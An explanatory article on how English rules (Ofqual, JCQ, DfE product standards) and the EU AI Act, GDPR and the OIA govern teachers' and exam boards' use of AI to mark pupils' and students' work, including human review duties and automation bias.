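Teachers mark some of the work that counts towards qualifications, such as history coursework. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents large exam boards, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help with this marking, once the schools have considered data privacy (*AI Use in Assessments*, 2025). A human assessor must still review every piece of work "in its entirety", decide what mark it deserves whatever the AI suggests, and take responsibility for that mark. A teacher who reads only an AI summary of a 3,000-word essay before agreeing with the AI's mark would break the rule, even if the mark was right.

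The rules on records are weaker. JCQ requires teachers to show how they awarded coursework marks against the criteria, which should apply whether or not AI helped. It also tells them to keep clear records when a pupil's own use of AI affects the mark. But JCQ doesn't tell schools in its guidance to keep the mark that an AI suggested to the teacher. Without that record, a school can't tell how often its teachers disagree with the software, and a pupil who appeals can't find out whether the teacher changed the suggested mark.

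### Homework, practice essays and tutoring

A practice essay doesn't count towards a qualification, so neither the Ofqual rule nor the JCQ rule applies to it. A teacher could let an AI tool mark a mock exam without reading the answers, but she would break JCQ's rule if she marked coursework the same way. The software may look identical in both cases, so schools need to make clear to staff which work the rules cover.

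The Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards* are the closest thing to a national rule for everyday use. They are guidance for schools and suppliers and deal mainly with harm to pupils. Under the standards, products should log what pupils type and what the AI replies, and alert a member of staff to harmful content and to signs that a child may be disclosing abuse or another danger. When a product blocks something, it should tell the pupil in language that suits their age. Staff without technical training should be able to understand its reports.

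These standards require alerts to go to a person, much as they do with Khanmigo and ChatGPT. They don't require anyone to approve a mark or a comment. If a chatbot wrongly tells a pupil that her essay lacks evidence, the school should have a log of the mistake, but it wouldn't trigger an alert.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, a law from 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as "high-risk". In education, that means systems intended to do any of the following:

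- decide who gets into a school or course, or which one they attend
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assess what level of education a person should receive or can have access to
- watch for cheating during tests.

The second of these matters most for feedback. It covers institutions at every level and isn't limited to exams, so it seems to include an AI that marks weekly homework and chooses the next exercises. However, the Act's preamble justifies the classification on the grounds that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and it is hard to argue that marking one spelling test does that.

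The European Commission's 2026 guidelines for educators are advice and can't change what the Act classes as high-risk, but the uses they list are good examples for working out what that category covers. Marking short answers is plainly an evaluation of learning. Producing a worksheet at three levels of difficulty probably isn't, unless the software also decides which pupil gets which level. Step-by-step tutoring is harder to classify, because the software has to assess each answer to choose the next question.

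Some systems on the list can escape the classification if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare for a human assessment or check one that a person has already finished. The preamble's example of a check is software that compares a teacher's new grades with her usual pattern and flags anything odd. A company's claim that a draft mark is only preparation would be weak if the draft influences the teacher's final mark, as suggested marks may have done for the Greek teachers. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so an AI tutor that builds a picture of each pupil's abilities might not qualify.

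### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
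- stop the system safely.

The right amount of oversight depends on the risk, how independently the system works and where it is used. Article 26 also requires the school or exam authority to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and to give them the support they need. A teaching assistant who can see a wrong mark but isn't allowed to change it wouldn't be enough, and a teacher with 200 marks to check in a free period probably wouldn't be either.

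Schools must also tell pupils when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and must keep any of the system's logs that they control for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for a pupil who gets a mark in June and first questions it the following January.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems in education, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027. A school that buys a marking system now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it makes sense to ask the seller how a teacher can override a mark.

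### A system that marks 70% of answers alone

Suppose an exam board uses an AI to mark 10,000 written answers. The board sends the 3,000 answers with the lowest confidence scores to human markers and issues the other 7,000 marks without human review, which is close to what Texas does.

| Where the marks are used | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exam for a regulated qualification | No | Probably yes, with active oversight and a legal basis for automated decisions |
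| Coursework that teachers mark | No | Probably yes, on the same conditions |
| Homework | No Ofqual or JCQ rule against it | Yes, but the system is probably high-risk |

In England, the exam board would break Ofqual's rule because no person has judged those 7,000 answers. Even if the rule applies to a student's mark and not to each answer, as a lawyer might argue, the AI would still be the primary marker, which Williamson's wording also rules out. It would rarely be the "sole" marker of a paper. If every student writes 20 answers and each answer independently has a 70% chance of skipping review, only about one student in 1,250 would have a paper marked entirely by AI (0.7 to the power of 20).

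It is less clear whether a board may let AI give all 10,000 marks if a person then checks every one. Ofqual's definition of an assessor includes someone who reviews marking, which seems to allow this, but the words "primary marker" seem to forbid it. JCQ's rule for coursework is clearer. It allows an AI's suggestion as long as the teacher reads everything and makes the decision.

The AI Act doesn't set a share of outputs that a person must see. Article 14 does generally require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for marks. Article 14 therefore seems to allow routing, but not ignoring the 7,000 accepted answers altogether, because people who never look at them can't notice when the system marks them wrongly. A random check of 5% would mean reading 350. If 2% of the accepted marks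 were badly wrong, the sample would contain about seven of them, which should be enough to make someone look further. The Act doesn't specify whether a sample like this is enough, or how large it should be.

The board would also need a way to override a mark that nobody had looked at. The obvious way would be to offer a free re-mark by a person on request.

A separate test under data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a school-leaving exam probably counts as a significant effect, but a homework mark probably doesn't. The right has exceptions, for example when a national law authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. It is unclear how the article applies to a grade that combines some human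 marks with many automated ones. Individual countries can also have stricter exam rules.

The UK has loosened its version of this law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most such decisions automatically if people can contest them and have a person intervene. In England, then, the main obstacle to the 70% system is Ofqual's rule.

### Does a duty to review protect pupils?

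Defenders of mandatory review argue that somebody has to be responsible for a mark. Ofqual's chief regulator made a similar argument in January 2026 in Tes, a magazine for teachers, writing that students who sit GCSEs and A levels enter an "implied social contract". They accept standardised tests in return for results that have real value, and that contract depends on public confidence in the marking. A commentary in FE News likewise attributes the ban on AI as sole marker to concern about what makes assessment trustworthy, not to a rejection of technology. When a teacher has read the work, a pupil who disagrees with a coursework mark can also ask which part of the criteria it missed, and the teacher should be able to answer.

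Critics reply that a person who hasn't really looked at the AI's output is responsible for it in name only. Borchers and colleagues found that nearly half of the teachers on Tutoria never edited a draft, and an observer can't tell whether a teacher read an unedited draft carefully or just clicked to approve it. *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an article on the British higher education site Wonkhe, quotes Ofqual's working paper on the danger of "uncritical human review" and its warning that people may be worse at checking than at doing the original task.

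Appeals also don't depend on someone having reviewed the mark beforehand. In Texas, a person rescores an answer on request even if the engine alone gave the original mark. Defenders of mandatory review can fairly answer that it also covers pupils whose parents or districts would never ask for a rescore.

The evidence for the critics' point about clicking is fairly strong, but it is more useful for deciding how to review than for arguing that review is pointless. The working paper, as quoted by Wonkhe, says that having the human and the AI mark in parallel "avoids anchoring". JCQ's rule comes close to this by requiring the teacher to decide the mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool", but it doesn't require her to decide before she sees those outcomes. The rule could add that requirement by asking for a provisional mark first, as the Princeton tool did, and a school could check the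 software's log to see whether teachers had complied.

The other complaint is that mandatory review removes most of the time saved by using AI. In an invented example, a teacher spends five hours marking 30 essays, at ten minutes each. If an AI drafts the comments but she still reads every essay properly, each one might take seven minutes, which saves her an hour and a half. If the AI marked 21 of the essays alone and she marked the other nine, she would save three and a half hours. On these figures, the duty to review adds two hours to her marking for each set of essays.

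According to Wonkhe, Ofqual accepts in a working paper that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. Educators in the Jisc pilot had noticed the same problem. Exam boards still see some room to save time, though. NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, offers teachers guidance in *Using AI with confidence* on using AI to reduce the workload of marking that counts towards a qualification.

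Defenders of these rules can reply that saving time isn't the only reason to use AI. The Michigan teaching assistants saved almost no time with FeedbackWriter, but they gave students more feedback. An AI that marks after the teacher could also compare its marks with hers on all 30 essays and flag the largest gaps, whereas a colleague might have time to second-mark only five. That would make the marking more careful, though no quicker. This argument is good for GCSE coursework but poor for weekly homework, where the alternative to an unreviewed AI comment is often no comment at all. England's rules sensibly don't apply to homework.

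The industry argues that sending only some AI-marked answers to people can focus human effort where it is needed. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of answers. The system sent low-confidence answers to people and kept a record of every decision. The association says that human markers also get tired and become inconsistent, which is why exam boards already moderate and double-mark. However, it doesn't say what share of answers skipped review or how large the disagreements were. On 20,000 answers, 91% agreement would leave 1,800 that didn't match. Williamson thinks the evidence doesn't yet support AI marking of important exams in general, and that each qualification needs its own evidence.

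Ofqual has asked awarding organisations whether regulation is a barrier to innovative uses of AI (Ofqual, *Regulatory efficiency report 2026*, 2026).

### Complaints, enforcement and academic judgement

Ofqual doesn't appear to have published any action against an awarding organisation over AI marking. Ofqual's *Qualifications that work for learners and accountability when they don’t* (2025) introduces the Chief Regulator's Rebuke for less serious breaches of its rules, and this might suit a minor AI marking case. In the EU, there can't yet be a ruling on Article 14 in schools because the duty hasn't started. Once it has, a company that ignores it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Each country decides whether its public bodies, which include many schools, can be fined.

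The AI Act will also let people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but it doesn't give them a right to a new mark.

The most active legal debate in 2026 has been about universities. Ofqual doesn't regulate ordinary degrees, and students in England and Wales take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). By law, the OIA can't consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgement, such as a student's argument that an essay was good enough to deserve 65 instead of 58.

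In the October Wonkhe article, Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and its draft new rules describe it as a decision that only someone with the right expertise can make. The OIA can examine whether an expert ever formed an opinion, because that is a question of fact. If a lecturer merely approved the software's 58, the student would only need to argue that no academic had judged the essay, not that it was worth 65.

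An MBA student complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. In a case summary from July 2025, the OIA thought it fair to rely more on the marker's account of the process than on an AI detection tool's result. Dickinson thinks this defence will be harder to use once AI is officially part of the marking, because the marker's account will have to include what the software did.

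His argument is a prediction, and neither the OIA nor a court seems to have ruled on a mark that an AI proposed and an academic approved. The risk to universities is also smaller than the title of his article suggests. A lecturer who reads the dissertation, considers the AI's mark and agrees with it has still made an academic judgement. If she hadn't, the OIA could recommend that the university have the work marked again, but it wouldn't choose a new mark. The larger risk for a university is that many students on the same course could make the same complaint.

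A lecturer's own notes and provisional mark, saved before the AI's mark appeared, would be good evidence that she had formed a view. But the system's log could help the student instead if it showed that the lecturer had spent 40 seconds on a 12,000-word dissertation.
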